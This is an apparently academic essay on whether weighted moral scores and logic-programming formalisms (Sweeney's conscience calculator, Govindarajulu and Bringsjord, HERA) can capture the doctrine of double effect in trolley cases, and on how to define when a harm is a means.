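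Sweeney's model yields a recognisable form of self-defence, the case Aquinas began with, but makes the permission depend on what the attacker intends rather than what the defender intends. An attacker who planned the attack has a right to life worth 0.001, so an AI may kill him to save one victim if killing is a last resort, though Sweeney had not yet worked out how to define a last resort in numbers. The model limits the response to lesser attacks. Someone about to stub another person's toe on purpose loses protection only against pain up to perhaps 10, 100 or 1,000 times what he would cause. An attacker who is dangerous through no fault of his own keeps nearly all of his right to life, so a bystander AI could not kill him to save the person he is about to kill.

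### What readers objected to

Few people commented on the posts, but some raised good objections. A reader of the first post guessed that a decent calculator of human values would need terabytes of information, and put the plausible minimum at a few gigabytes, about the size of the human genome. The reader thought a much rougher version might still be useful, but warned that a powerful system optimising for it would tend to exploit its errors. Sweeney agreed that the job would be extremely hard and said he wanted a rough starting point.

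That reader also suggested checking the weights against the damages that civil courts award for different kinds of harm. This is perhaps the most useful proposal in the exchange, because it would test the weights against something other than Sweeney's intuitions. He replied that he had so far looked only at criminal sentences and did not expect a first version based on his own values to agree particularly well with civil damages.

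The sharpest comment on the March update was that the code was a set of hard-coded variables with suggestive names and no connection to reality. Naming a variable "harm's way" does not help a machine identify who is in harm's way. Sweeney answered that the first AGIs probably wouldn't be able to derive a consistent ethics, so it would be worth having one ready for them to connect to their picture of the world later. That is a reason to write the equations early, but it does not explain how a machine would make the connection. His own instructions were to run the program but not to trust its outputs.

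An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum questioned whether the conscience calculator needs its list of breaches. A machine that could recognise every breach, including ones like discouraging responsibility, could presumably also understand a single instruction to do what its user would want after long reflection. Sweeney replied that a weaker AI could translate each plan into numbers and return a go or no-go, and a stronger AI could act only on plans that passed. The weaker AI would not need to grasp what a wise person would want, which he thought much harder than spotting a theft. The commenter remained doubtful, noting that many breaches on the list are far more complicated than whether a plan directly kills someone.

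### The doctrine's conditions in the model

Proportionality has a clear counterpart in the model, which compares the harm of acting with the harm of not acting and supplies the number that the doctrine leaves open. The model also covers versions of the doctrine that require the agent to look for a less harmful way, as long as that way is among the options, because it will have a lower total.

The calculus partly captures the condition that the act not be wrong in itself. Theft, lying and killing count against an option however well things turn out, and Sweeney, like anyone applying the doctrine, had to write the list of such acts himself. But something else on the same level can outweigh an act on his list, so the list rules out no act absolutely. When every option involves some breach, the calculator still picks one.

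Intention appears in several places in the calculus, but none is quite where the doctrine requires it. It helps determine which level a breach belongs on, and it can almost abolish an attacker's rights. For the AGI's own choices, Sweeney assumes the machine is incapable of malice, and he left the effect of bad intent in human agents for later work. Kamm's driver, who turns the trolley because he wants his enemy dead, therefore gets the same score as a driver who regrets the death. Sweeney's definition of a right-to-life violation mentions "intentional or negligent" killing, but he counts the bystander's act in Switch as a violation. She neither aims at the workman's death nor overlooks it, so "intentional" must here include merely foreseen deaths, which the doctrine distinguishes from intended ones.

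The equation has no term for the condition on means, as Loop shows most directly. The extra track makes the workman's death necessary for saving the five, but he is no more in harm's way than in Switch, because the five would stop the trolley before it reached him. His culpability is also the same. Since the inputs are identical, the equation gives both cases the same weight, and the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley in either.

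In those two cases the model is stricter than the usual reading of the doctrine, but it can also be laxer. In a variation on Foot's beggar, a doctor has six patients in one ward. One needs a simple treatment and has agreed to donate his organs if he dies. The other five need those organs. The doctor could leave him untreated so that he dies and the five live. She would then be letting one person die, for a penalty of 1, whereas treating him would mean letting five die, for a penalty of 5. All six are in front of her, so every death is on the same level. Unless the modeller adds some further breach, the model's result is that she should withhold the treatment. The doctrine forbids this because she would intend his death as a means of saving the others.

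## Whether a weighted score can express a constraint

Sweeney's equation has no term for whether someone is used as a means. Any score that omits this from its inputs has the same problem, and tuning the weights cannot fix it. Adding a term does fix it, but leaves the harder questions of what form the term should take and how much of the doctrine a calculus has captured if the modeller has to supply that term.

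### The argument from missing inputs

The argument has three premises.

1. A scored model's verdict on an option depends only on the inputs it receives. If two cases have the same inputs, they get the same score.
2. Switch and Loop can have the same inputs, if the inputs are the number of deaths, where everyone stands in relation to the danger, and how culpable each person is.
3. Turning the trolley kills the one workman as a side effect in Switch and as a means in Loop.

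A score computed from only those inputs must therefore be the same in the two cases, so it cannot reflect the difference between a means and a side effect. The first premise is true of any function, so the argument does not depend on the score being a simple sum. It also applies to a neural network with billions of parameters if the network receives only those inputs.

A reader who agrees with Thomson that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop might not object to this result, because she wants identical verdicts there. The two bombers are a better example for her, provided that both raids shorten the war by the same amount. Nobody who accepts the doctrine thinks the raids are morally equivalent, but a score that counts deaths, exposure, culpability and benefits cannot distinguish them.

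All this is a result about inputs, and the modeller can always add one.

### A penalty for using someone

Take a formula made up purely for illustration, whose weights nobody defends:

cost = deaths caused + 2 for each person killed + 4 for each person used as a means

The agent may choose an option if the number of deaths it prevents is greater than its total penalty. The killing penalty represents Foot's distinction between doing and allowing, and the means penalty represents double effect.

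| Case | Cost | Deaths prevented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | permitted |
| Footbridge | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 5 | forbidden |
| Footbridge with eight on the track | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 8 | permitted |
| Loop, if the death counts as a means | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 5 | forbidden |
| Loop, if it does not | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | permitted |
| The hospital's gas | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | permitted |

Loop has two rows because philosophers dispute whether the harm in it is a means, and the formula cannot settle that. Either the person who fills in the label must decide, or a further procedure must work it out from the causes. The formula permits the gas, as it should if the aim is to copy the doctrine.

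Many other weights would give the standard verdicts in Switch and Footbridge, so matching these two cases, the most famous in the literature, is almost no evidence that the weights are right. With five people on the track, any killing penalty below 4 permits the bystander to turn the trolley in Switch, and any penalties for killing and using someone that total more than 4 forbid her to push the man in Footbridge. A modeller could therefore drop the killing penalty and set the penalty for using someone at 1,000. The bystander could then push the man only if doing so saved at least 1,002 people, whereas the original weights require only eight.

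The formula also applies to the doctor who could let one patient die so that his organs save five others. If a death she allows counts as 1, like any other, the penalty for withholding treatment is 1 for his death plus 4 for using him, which equals the five lives saved. Under the rule above, a tie does not justify withholding treatment, so she must treat him. This improves on Sweeney's model, under which she could withhold treatment, but a sixth patient in need of an organ would reverse the result.

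### Finite weights, thresholds and lexical priority

A prohibition that gives way at eight lives could still be a constraint on the account in Kagan's (1992) *The Structure of Normative Ethics*. Kagan holds that a constraint against harming people can have weight without being absolute, and that the point at which enough good outweighs it could in principle be as low as five lives. But he thinks that anyone trying to capture what people actually believe will have to set the point extremely high, and absolutists set it at infinity. By that standard the illustrative formula is a weak constraint, though it does resemble the less strict, secular version of the doctrine.

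There are at least three ways to build in a stronger constraint, and they can lead to different choices when the agent has more than two options. Suppose 20 people are in danger, and the agent can save them either by pushing one man in front of a trolley or by diverting the trolley, which would kill four people as a side effect.

A finite weight works as an exchange rate. Pushing the man scores 7 and diverting the trolley scores 4 × 3 = 12. Both are below 20, so both are permissible, and a machine that chose the option with the lower score would push the man, even though diverting the trolley would save everyone without using anybody. The rate also stays the same at any scale, so the machine could use a hundred people to save 701.

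A threshold determines whether an option is allowed at all. Suppose the rule is that nobody may be used unless at least 50 lives are at stake. With 20 in danger, the machine can only divert. With 60 in danger, it may also push, and it picks the option with the lower score. If the constraint has no force once the threshold is met, pushing scores 3 and diverting scores 12, so the machine pushes. If the means penalty still applies, pushing scores 7, and the machine still pushes. A larger penalty, say 10 or more, would make it divert. The calculus therefore needs both a threshold for when the agent may consider using someone and a rule for how much doing so then counts against the option.

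Lexical priority puts uses of people in a separate column and compares that column first. Diverting then ranks above pushing however many people are in danger. It would still rank higher if the diverted trolley killed six. Six deaths score 18, which is below 20 and so passes the test of proportion, and any number of side-effect deaths that passes this test ranks above a single death as a means. An absolutist will accept this, but to others it looks like an unwelcome consequence of ruling out exceptions.

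A very large weight works much like lexical priority, at least when every outcome is certain. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, so if each life counts as one, a penalty of ten billion for using someone would forbid it whenever the only benefit is saving the lives of existing people. A finite penalty is therefore enough to produce the traditional Catholic verdict in such cases.

The most developed attempt to put constraints into formulas comes from the legal scholars Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Morality, And Economics* (2008) and later in the book *Law, Economics, and Morality*. They start from cost-benefit analysis, which judges an act or a legal rule only by how good its outcomes are. They object that this gives no priority to such things as autonomy, basic liberties and keeping promises. They favour moderate deontology, which gives these priority but lets enough good override them.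 They concede that moderate deontology arguably lacks rigour, so they propose testing any act that infringes a constraint with a mathematical threshold function. The simplest such function would permit the act only if its net benefit exceeds some amount T, which may itself depend on the circumstances.

In their treatment of measures against terrorism, the threshold for intended harm depends on how probable an attack is and how culpable the aggressor is, while unintended harm has its own threshold function. The analysis therefore includes the doctrine's distinction, but as an initial choice between thresholds. Somebody has to decide whether the harm is intended before doing the mathematics, so the economist is in the same position as the modeller who entered a 4 for the man on the footbridge.

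### Whether moral factors add up

The illustrative formula assumes that using someone adds the same penalty to any option, whatever its other features. Kagan (1988) attacked this assumption in *The additive fallacy*. His immediate target was a style of argument that James Rachels had made famous. In Rachels's example, Smith drowns a boy in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

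The conclusion follows only if killing makes the same difference everywhere. If it adds a fixed amount to the wrongness of an act, then a pair of cases in which it adds nothing shows that the amount is zero. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Kagan pointed out that someone could produce another pair, as carefully matched as Rachels's, in which killing does seem far worse. The two pairs would then prove opposite things. Kagan also asked why the factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way. Kamm likewise defends the principle that a property can behave differently in different contexts.

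Warren Quinn replied that Rachels had measured the wrong thing. In Quinn's view, the distinction between doing and allowing concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been much harder to justify. He points out that the police need less reason than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Anyone setting weights should therefore base the penalty for using someone on how many lives would be needed to justify it, not on how wicked it is when nothing does.

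Other writers have proposed factors that multiply. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, considers people who endanger others while reasonably but wrongly believing they are permitted to. He holds that such a person is liable to defensive harm equal to the harm they risk causing multiplied by their degree of responsibility. Someone with no responsibility is therefore liable to no harm, however great the danger, and a fixed deduction for innocence could not give that result at every level of danger. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, traces two justifications for harming people, liability and lesser evil, to the same underlying variables. In his account, each justification uses a different proportionality relation between those variables, so a single sum could not serve for both.

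Consent causes the same difficulty for the means penalty. Suppose the man on the footbridge begs the bystander to push him, and his consent cancels the objection to using him. An additive score would represent this by subtracting 4 for consent. But then a consenting workman in Switch has a cost of 3 − 4 = −1, and the bystander may kill him with the trolley even if this saves nobody.

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, shows that some failures of this kind occur whatever the weights. He represents each factor as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The agent may act if the total is at least zero. In one example, which Keeling takes from John Horty, a runner stays at home if it is only hot or only raining. He goes out if it is neither, and also if it is both, because the rain makes the heat bearable. Let *a* be the weight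 of heat and *b* the weight of rain. Heat without rain keeps him in, so *a* − *b* < 0. Rain without heat also keeps him in, so *b* − *a* < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist.

A defender of addition can reply that the real factor was discomfort, not heat or rain. Keeling grants that this reply is reasonable, but his main argument concerns two patterns that are harder to explain away. In the first, either of two factors is enough to permit an act, and in the second, only both together are enough. If a total of zero does not permit the act, the model cannot represent the first pattern, because *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* would both have to be positive. If a total of zero does permit it, the model cannot represent the second, because both would have to be negative. He argues that no plausible modification of the model avoids this problem.

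The illustrative formula can produce both patterns, though for forbidding an act rather than permitting it, because the pass mark moves with the number of lives at stake. When two people can be saved, either killing someone (penalty 3) or letting him die in order to use him (penalty 5) is enough to forbid the act. When six can be saved, neither is enough alone, but killing someone in order to use him (penalty 7) is. I leave open whether Keeling would count this as a plausible modification, though the changes in the pass mark do at least reflect the number of lives at stake. A moving pass mark does not help with consent, because the effect of consent, like that of rain in the runner example, depends on what else is present.

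The modeller can account for consent by changing the input. If the penalty of 4 applies to using someone *without his consent*, the total penalty for the willing man is 3 in both Switch and Footbridge, and the absurd result disappears. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recommends this kind of revision as a general policy. It seems better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, and worse for a vicious one, which looks like a counterexample to adding up the values of virtue and happiness. Schwarz answers that what matters in both cases is whether people get what they deserve. He regards additivity as a rule for drawing up the list of ultimate values, so one should revise any list whose values do not add up.

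I find this persuasive, but it makes additivity a much less interesting property for a moral calculus to have. A modeller who may redefine the inputs whenever the sum gives an unwelcome answer can always keep the calculus additive. "Used as a means" is already an input of this sort. It describes how the man, the trolley and the push fit together in the agent's plan, rather than any of them separately. Someone who has worked out whether it applies, and whether consent cancels it, has already done most of the moral reasoning.

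### Rewriting a theory as a value to maximise

Philosophers call the general version of this manoeuvre *consequentializing*, which means rewriting a moral theory as an instruction to bring about as much of some value as possible. For every choice the theory covers, one assigns a high value to the outcome of any permitted act and a low value to the outcome of any forbidden act, then tells the agent to maximise value. For this to work, the outcome has to include the act itself, so that a world in which the bystander pushed the man differs from one in which the man fell.

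A weighted score also has to include who does the act. Kagan's example of a constraint is that he may not kill an innocent person even if it is the only way to save two other innocent people from being killed. If a calculus gave every killing the same negative value, whoever committed it, he should kill the one, since one killing would score better than two. Raising the penalty makes no difference, because it applies equally to every killing. To reproduce the constraint, the score has to count his own killings more heavily than other people's, so two agents who face the same emergency will be maximising different things.

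Timing also matters. If the value ignored it, Sweeney's villain with the trap door would be choosing between one murder of his own and five. A value that makes him refuse must give special weight to the killing he would commit *now*. This is consistent, and a programmer can easily index a penalty to an agent and a time. The illustrative formula does so implicitly, by penalizing only what the option under consideration would do.

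The doctrine says that the bystander in Switch *may* turn the trolley, and leaves open whether she has to. A machine that maximises its score must turn it, because turning the trolley scores 5 − 3 = 2 and doing nothing scores 0. Keeling notes that the additive model has trouble with acts that are morally best without being required. The modeller can avoid the problem by using the score as a test that an option passes or fails, or by giving every permitted option the same value. The second solution follows the recipe exactly, but it makes the value look even more like a list of verdicts written as numbers.

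The usual objection to consequentializing a moral theory is that it matches the verdicts but loses the reasons. In the consequentialized theory, the bystander may not push the man because pushing him has a low value, but it has a low value only because it is forbidden. Kagan (1992) separates the factors that make acts right or wrong from the foundations that explain why those factors matter, and observes that two people can agree on all the factors while disagreeing about the foundations. One might think that using people is wrong because rational bargainers would choose rules against it, and the other because such rules have the best results. A score can record the factors they agree on, but not their different explanations of why those factors matter.

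The modeller cannot list every situation the machine will ever meet. If that were possible, the machine would probably not need the foundations, but a value read off from known verdicts gives no guidance about a case that nobody has judged yet. Kagan expects foundations to help with such cases by settling the precise content of a factor and what it outweighs. Whether the right penalty is 4 or 1,000 is a question of this kind, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer it by studying Switch and Footbridge more closely.

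### Whether rights can do the doctrine's work

The doctrine might rest on people's rights, as Quinn proposed. He distinguished direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves someone in order to further her purpose, and the victim is harmed through being involved. In indirect agency, she either does not intend to involve the victim, or the involvement she intends does not contribute to the harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, direct agency does not require the harm itself to be useful. Pushing the man off the footbridge is direct agency because the bystander wants his body on the track, even if she would be delighted to see him survive. On Quinn's view, people have a claim not to be involved in other people's plans in this way. Enough benefit can outweigh that claim, but harm through direct agency needs more benefit to justify it than the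 same harm through indirect agency. The means penalty represents something close to this, and Quinn's view adds a reason for it.

Kershnar and Kelly, in *The Right-Based Criticism of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argue that rights make the doctrine false or unimportant. They think the norm the doctrine protects must be a right, rather than simply a norm against harm. A celebrity who falls in love may break her fans' hearts without wronging them, because they have no right that she not do so, and consent can make an intentional harm permissible because it waives a right. But it is normally wrong to infringe a stringent right, whether the agent intends the infringement or merely foresees it. So the strong version of the doctrine, on which an act is right if it has a desirable result and intentionally infringes no norm, is false. The weak version, on which it is worse to infringe a norm intentionally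 than foreseeably, other things being equal, may be true but hardly ever matters.

They describe the alternative as a "rights calculation". One adds up the infringements, weighted by how stringent each right is and how far the act infringes it, perhaps with some allowance for consequences. One needs to ask about intentions only if the result is a tie. The illustrative formula shows the effect if the killing penalty rises from 2 to 100 and the means penalty stays at 4. The total penalty is then 101 for turning the trolley in Switch and 105 for pushing the man in Footbridge. The distinction between means and side effect changes the verdict only if there are 102 to 105 people on the track. Both acts are forbidden if there are fewer and permitted if there are more.

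Kershnar and Kelly's best case for such a high penalty is about two lifeguards driving a jeep to save five swimmers. A man left unconscious by an epileptic fit is lying across the only road. If they drive over him they will kill him, and if they stop the five will drown. His death would do nothing to help the swimmers, so the strong version of the doctrine permits them to drive on. Kershnar and Kelly think it obvious that they must stop. I agree, but the numbers are the same as in Switch, and a right stringent enough to forbid driving on ought to forbid the bystander from turning the trolley too, unless something else separates the cases. Thomson's 1985 theory may separate them, since the jeep is a new threat and the trolley an existing one. A sum of infringements weighted by stringency can't capture that difference unless stringency itself varies with how the harm comes about.

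A second case seems weaker to me. An invading army straps children to the front of its tanks, with their heads at the vulnerable joint below the turret. The defenders' shells will kill the children wherever they strike, but the gunners can aim better by targeting the heads. Kershnar and Kelly think the gunners may do this if they may fire at all, and that the doctrine wrongly forbids aiming this way because it uses the children as a means. But if the children vanished, a hit on the joint would still stop the tank. At most, the gunners use the position of the heads as a guide, and harming the children does not help stop the tank.

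An obvious objection is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If Quinn is right, nobody can say what rights people have without mentioning the plans of others whose actions affect them, so intention is part of the right rather than a tiebreaker added afterwards. Kershnar and Kelly reply that this leads to a regress. If the doctrine forbids intentionally infringing a norm, and that norm is itself a right against intentionally infringing a norm, then the doctrine forbids intentionally infringing a right against intentionally infringing a right, and so on without end. They add that one person could have a right over what another intends only by owning the other's body or thoughts, which nobody does.

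The regress is like a recursive definition with no base case. Moschella (2023) supplies a base case in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. She works within the natural law tradition that produced the doctrine, which holds that one may never intend damage to a basic human good, such as life, health or knowledge. Absolute rights correspond to that prohibition. The right not to be intentionally killed can be defined in terms of an intention and a death, without reference to any further norm, so the regress ends there.

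This answers the regress, but Kershnar and Kelly had anticipated a norm against intended harm and rejected it because people may intend harm to those who consent to it or who attack them. Moschella denies both points. She holds that intentionally damaging a basic good is wrong even if the victim consents, and that in legitimate self-defence a person intends to stop her attacker and accepts the injury as a side effect. The dispute is therefore about consent and self-defence, and a reader who thinks consent can make an intended harm acceptable will need a different base case. Quinn's formulation might provide one, if the right were a right not to be used without one's consent. Kershnar and Kelly would then ask why a right should cover only acts done with that intention, when people ordinarily think an accidental trespass infringes their rights too. That is a fair question, though someone could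 have both a right not to be used and a right against trespass.

Moschella's defence of the doctrine offers little support for a scored model. She agrees with Kershnar and Kelly that the weak version, which a modest means penalty expresses, is trivial. She also denies that the proportionality condition is a matter of weighing. She allows that five unknown lives are more than one, but argues that if the one is your daughter or the five are escaped murderers, there is no common scale for comparing the options. In her version, an agent may accept a harmful side effect only if doing so violates no other moral norm, and the relevant norm is usually fairness. For example, she says that attackers considering whether to bomb a tiny munitions factory of no strategic importance in a crowded city should ask whether they would still do it if the people living there were their own citizens.

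A program could run a crude form of that test without any weights by swapping the identities of those who benefit and those who suffer, then checking whether the verdict changes. But Moschella thinks some partiality is reasonable, for instance towards one's family, so the program could not reject every verdict that changes, and the modeller would have to specify how much partiality to allow.

Moschella's view of Footbridge is the most awkward part of her account for a formula with a means penalty. She thinks it is wrong to push the man, but she does not think the pusher intends his death. The plan needs his body to block the trolley, and his death is a side effect of that. She thinks the push is wrong because it is unfair to force him to block the trolley. If he jumped of his own accord, she would call him heroic, provided he was not being unfair to anyone who depended on him. The illustrative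 formula forbids the push because of the 4-point penalty for using him, so it reaches the same verdict as Moschella and Quinn without representing what they disagree about.

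## Defining when a harm is a means

A formula can penalise using someone only after somebody has decided that pushing the man off the footbridge uses him. Several research groups have tried to derive that decision from a plain description of what happens. Most of their definitions resemble Thomson's test, in which we suppose that the one person had vanished. Applying them means removing something from the story and checking whether the five still survive. But the definitions differ in what is removed, so those that give the same results for Switch and Footbridge can give different results in other cases.

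### Taking away the person

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord start from Γ, a set of statements covering the physics of the situation, everyone's position, and the agent's beliefs and duties. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ follows from Γ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it does not. Written out formally, their conditions for an action α by agent a at time t in situation σ are:

- F1: nothing forbids the action. Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)), where O means "ought".
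- F2: the net benefit exceeds a threshold γ. Γ ⊢ Σ (μ(facts that α starts) − μ(facts that α ends)) > γ, where μ gives the value of a fact and the sum covers every moment from t + 1 to a time horizon H.
- F3a: the agent intends some good effect g. Γ ⊢ I(a, t, Holds(g, y)) for some later moment y.
- F3b: the agent intends no bad effect b. Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(b, y)) for any later moment y up to H.
- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good one. Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(b, t₁), Holds(g, t₂)), where ▷ means "is a means to".

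F3 and F4 also have matching versions for facts that stop holding, because ending something bad counts as a good effect and ending something good counts as a bad one. A further condition, that the agent would rather not face the choice at all, remains informal because it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute.

The published version of F1 has an extra negation sign before the O. Read literally, F1 would pass an action only if the program could *not* prove it permissible, which is the opposite of the accompanying explanation.

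The definition of ▷ has a similar problem. In words, a harm is a side effect if the good still comes about after one removes the people and objects involved in the harm, and otherwise it is a means. To express this, the paper defines ⊗(Γ, θ) as the statements in Γ that mention nothing on the list θ, and ⊙(b) as the list of things that b mentions. The harm b is then a means to g if

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(b)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂).

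But ⊗(Γ, ⊙(b)) already excludes the statements that mention the harmed person, so subtracting it from Γ leaves only the statements that mention him. In Footbridge, these give his position and the push. In Switch, they give his place on the side track. They don't describe how the trolley moves or where the others are standing, so they cannot establish who else survives, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. Dropping the subtraction gives ⊗(Γ, ⊙(b)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂), which matches the wording. The authors' program does distinguish the cases, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed formula.

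In their simulations, two people are on the main track, at positions 4 and 5. A third person is either at position 3 on the side track or on a bridge, from which the agent can push him onto position 3 of the main track. Each death has a value of −1 and everything else 0, so saving two people and killing one gives a net benefit of 1, which exceeds the γ of 0.5. Just under 40 statements describe each case. The program found that turning the trolley met every condition and that pushing the man failed only F4, so the prohibition on pushing depends entirely on the definition of a means.

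They did not simulate Loop, but under the corrected test the workman's death is a means, because without him the trolley would come round and kill the five. The bystander therefore may not turn the trolley.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is "far from perfect" and becomes unintuitive when the same object is involved in both events. Their example is a bat hitting a window. Taking away the bat and the window stops the window from breaking, but that is little help in deciding whether the hit was a means to the breaking.

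This flaw is more serious than the example suggests, because a harm and a benefit often fall on the same person. In one of the doctrine's standard applications, a doctor relieves a dying patient's pain with morphine, foreseeing that it will shorten her life. Suppose the program treats any fact it cannot derive as false, as systems of this kind commonly do. Without the statements about the patient, it cannot derive that she is comfortable, so her death counts as a means to her comfort. If the modeller instead records the benefit as "she is not in pain", that is true by default once those statements are removed, and her death counts as a side effect.

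### Labels and chains of events

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had been writing logic programs for the trolley cases since 2007. In their early programs, the rules for each case labeled the killing as intentional or unintentional, so the programs did not need a definition of a means. In Switch, a rule states that if the trolley turns and someone dies, the agent has saved the men by "niKill", an unintentional killing. In Footbridge, the corresponding rule uses "iKill", for an intentional killing. A constraint then rules out any option labeled "iKill", and the program chooses among the remaining options by comparing their consequences.

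Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that this gives the program the answer in advance. The Footbridge rule applies when a human stops the train and dies, but nothing in those conditions makes the killing intentional, so a programmer could have labelled it either way. Since the labels belong to particular cases, every new variation needs a new program, even if it differs from an old one only by a few metres of track.

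Their alternative separates the facts from the ethics. The factual layer contains things that can change, such as the train's position and who is alive, and the events that change them. Some events are the agent's actions. Others, such as the train moving to the next section or crashing into someone, happen automatically when their preconditions hold. The five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and another is on the bridge. A crash stops the train and kills the victim.

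The program traces consequences from an event to the facts it changes, then to the events those facts make possible, and so on. It treats one event as preventing another if the first removes something the second depends on, directly or further back in the chain, and the second never happens even though its other preconditions hold.

In the ethical layer, an event is bad if it ends something to which a person has a right, such as being alive. The program forbids an action that causes a bad event if that event brings about a good one or prevents another bad one. Two more rules cover actions that prevent good events. In Switch, turning the train prevents the crash into the five, while the crash into the one person prevents nothing. In Footbridge, the crash on section 2 stops the train before it reaches section 4 and so prevents the crash there, which is why the program forbids the push.

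The Loop case needs one extra rule, which sends a train from the end of the side track back towards the five. The crash that kills the workman now also keeps the train from reaching them, so the program forbids turning the train.

This improves on the labels because no statement in the factual layer mentions means or intentions. However, Berreby and colleagues merge the conditions on means and intention, because they hold that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. Their program therefore permits Kamm's driver to turn the trolley in order to kill his enemy, because the enemy's death prevents nothing.

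### Taking away the harm

Another approach keeps the person in the story but supposes that the harm did not happen. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality* (2015) applies this to the two bombing raids, treating a harm as a means if the goal would have failed without it. Only the terror bomber's goal would have failed, so only his killings are a means. In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya draw on Judea Pearl's work on causal models to show how a logic program can carry out such reasoning.

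Martin Mose Bentzen also built on Pearl in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas* (2016), which reduces the question of whether the doctrine permits an action to whether a certain formula is true. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned this approach into software that a robot can use to judge an action and explain its judgement. In HERA, the modeller writes an equation for each consequence, showing what it depends on. One event is a *but-for cause* of another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. In symbols, y is a but-for cause of φ in model M, when the agent chooses option w, if

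M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ.

M{¬y} is the same model with y forced to be false and every other equation unchanged. A harm is a means if it is a but-for cause of something good.

The table shows how this works for the three trolley cases. A stands for the bystander acting, D for the one person dying and V for the five dying. The equations for Switch come from the HERA paper, and those for the other two cases are straightforward extensions of them.

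| Case | Equation for D | Equation for V | Result of acting but forcing D to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | D := A | V := ¬A | the five live |
| Footbridge | D := A | V := ¬D | the five die |
| Loop | D := A | V := ¬A ∨ ¬D | the five die |

HERA therefore permits the bystander to act in Switch but not in Footbridge or Loop, because only in the latter two does the one person's death appear in the equation for the five deaths. Unlike the label "iKill", this equation describes how trolleys behave, so an engineer could check it by experiment.

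Choosing the equations can still involve an unstated moral judgment. In Footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, and would stop it even if he survived. Suppose the modeller adds a variable H for the trolley hitting him, with H := A, D := H and V := ¬H. Forcing D to be false now leaves H true, so the five live and the death counts only as a side effect. HERA would permit the push unless the modeller also gave a negative value to being hit. Classifying the death as a side effect matches Moschella's view that the pusher does not intend it, although she still thinks the push is wrong. The person-deleting test avoids the problem because it removes the man's body along with his death. Berreby and colleagues avoid it by treating the crash, which stops the trolley and kills him, as a single bad event.

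The definition matters in one of HERA's own examples, in which an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard. Throwing the biggest person into the sea would save the other three, but he would drown. HERA permits this, and Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have gone down with the boat anyway. But their model would permit it even if he could have survived the sinking. His leaving keeps the boat afloat whether or not he dies, so his death is not a but-for cause of the rescue. With his death valued at −1 and the three survivors at +3, the action also passes the proportionality test.

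HERA's condition on means also ignores the size of the harm. In another example, a care robot tells an elderly man that it will go to the junkyard if he does not exercise. The lie gives him a false belief, valued at −1, which leads him to exercise and become healthy, valued at +5. HERA forbids the lie because the false belief is a means. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a less welcome result from a system that reimplements HERA. A smart home had to turn on the lights to evacuate its residents from a fire at night. The modellers had valued the lights being on at −1, because they use electricity, and the residents' safety at +10. The lights were a but-for cause of the escape, so the system did not allow the evacuation.

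The system's developers could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now tentatively favour recording the electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The cost would then be a side effect, and the house could carry out the evacuation. But the same approach would make the footbridge man's death a separate consequence of the collision that kills him, so anyone who allows it for electricity needs a reason to forbid it for deaths.

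Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, extend HERA's models to record whom each event affects, and apply Kant's rule that nobody may be treated merely as a means. On their narrower definition, an action treats someone as a means if it affects him through something that helps to cause the agent's goal. On their broader one, affecting him through any consequence of the action is enough. The workman in Switch is a means only on the broader definition, so the rule forbids turning the trolley under that definition but not the narrower one. Bentzen and Lindner think the narrower definition is closer to ordinary usage, but leave the choice to the modeller.

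They also point out that their version of Kant's rule lets a man have his leg amputated to save his life, because he benefits from the goal. The doctrine of double effect, strictly applied, forbids the amputation because it never allows a harm as a means. Their version of Kant's rule is stricter in another way. It forbids Bob from giving Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. Everyone would be happier, but Alice's happiness is not part of Bob's goal.

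### Plans with several steps

A robot usually has to carry out a sequence of actions, and an effect of one action may matter only because of another action. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore defines a means for whole plans. A harmful fact is a means if the plan reaches its goal but would not if that fact were removed from the effects of some of the plan's actions.

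The words "some of" in the definition require checking every combination of occurrences. Suppose a plan turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing the light from either action alone makes no difference, but removing it from both leaves the room dark. Removing every occurrence doesn't always work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting one changes it.

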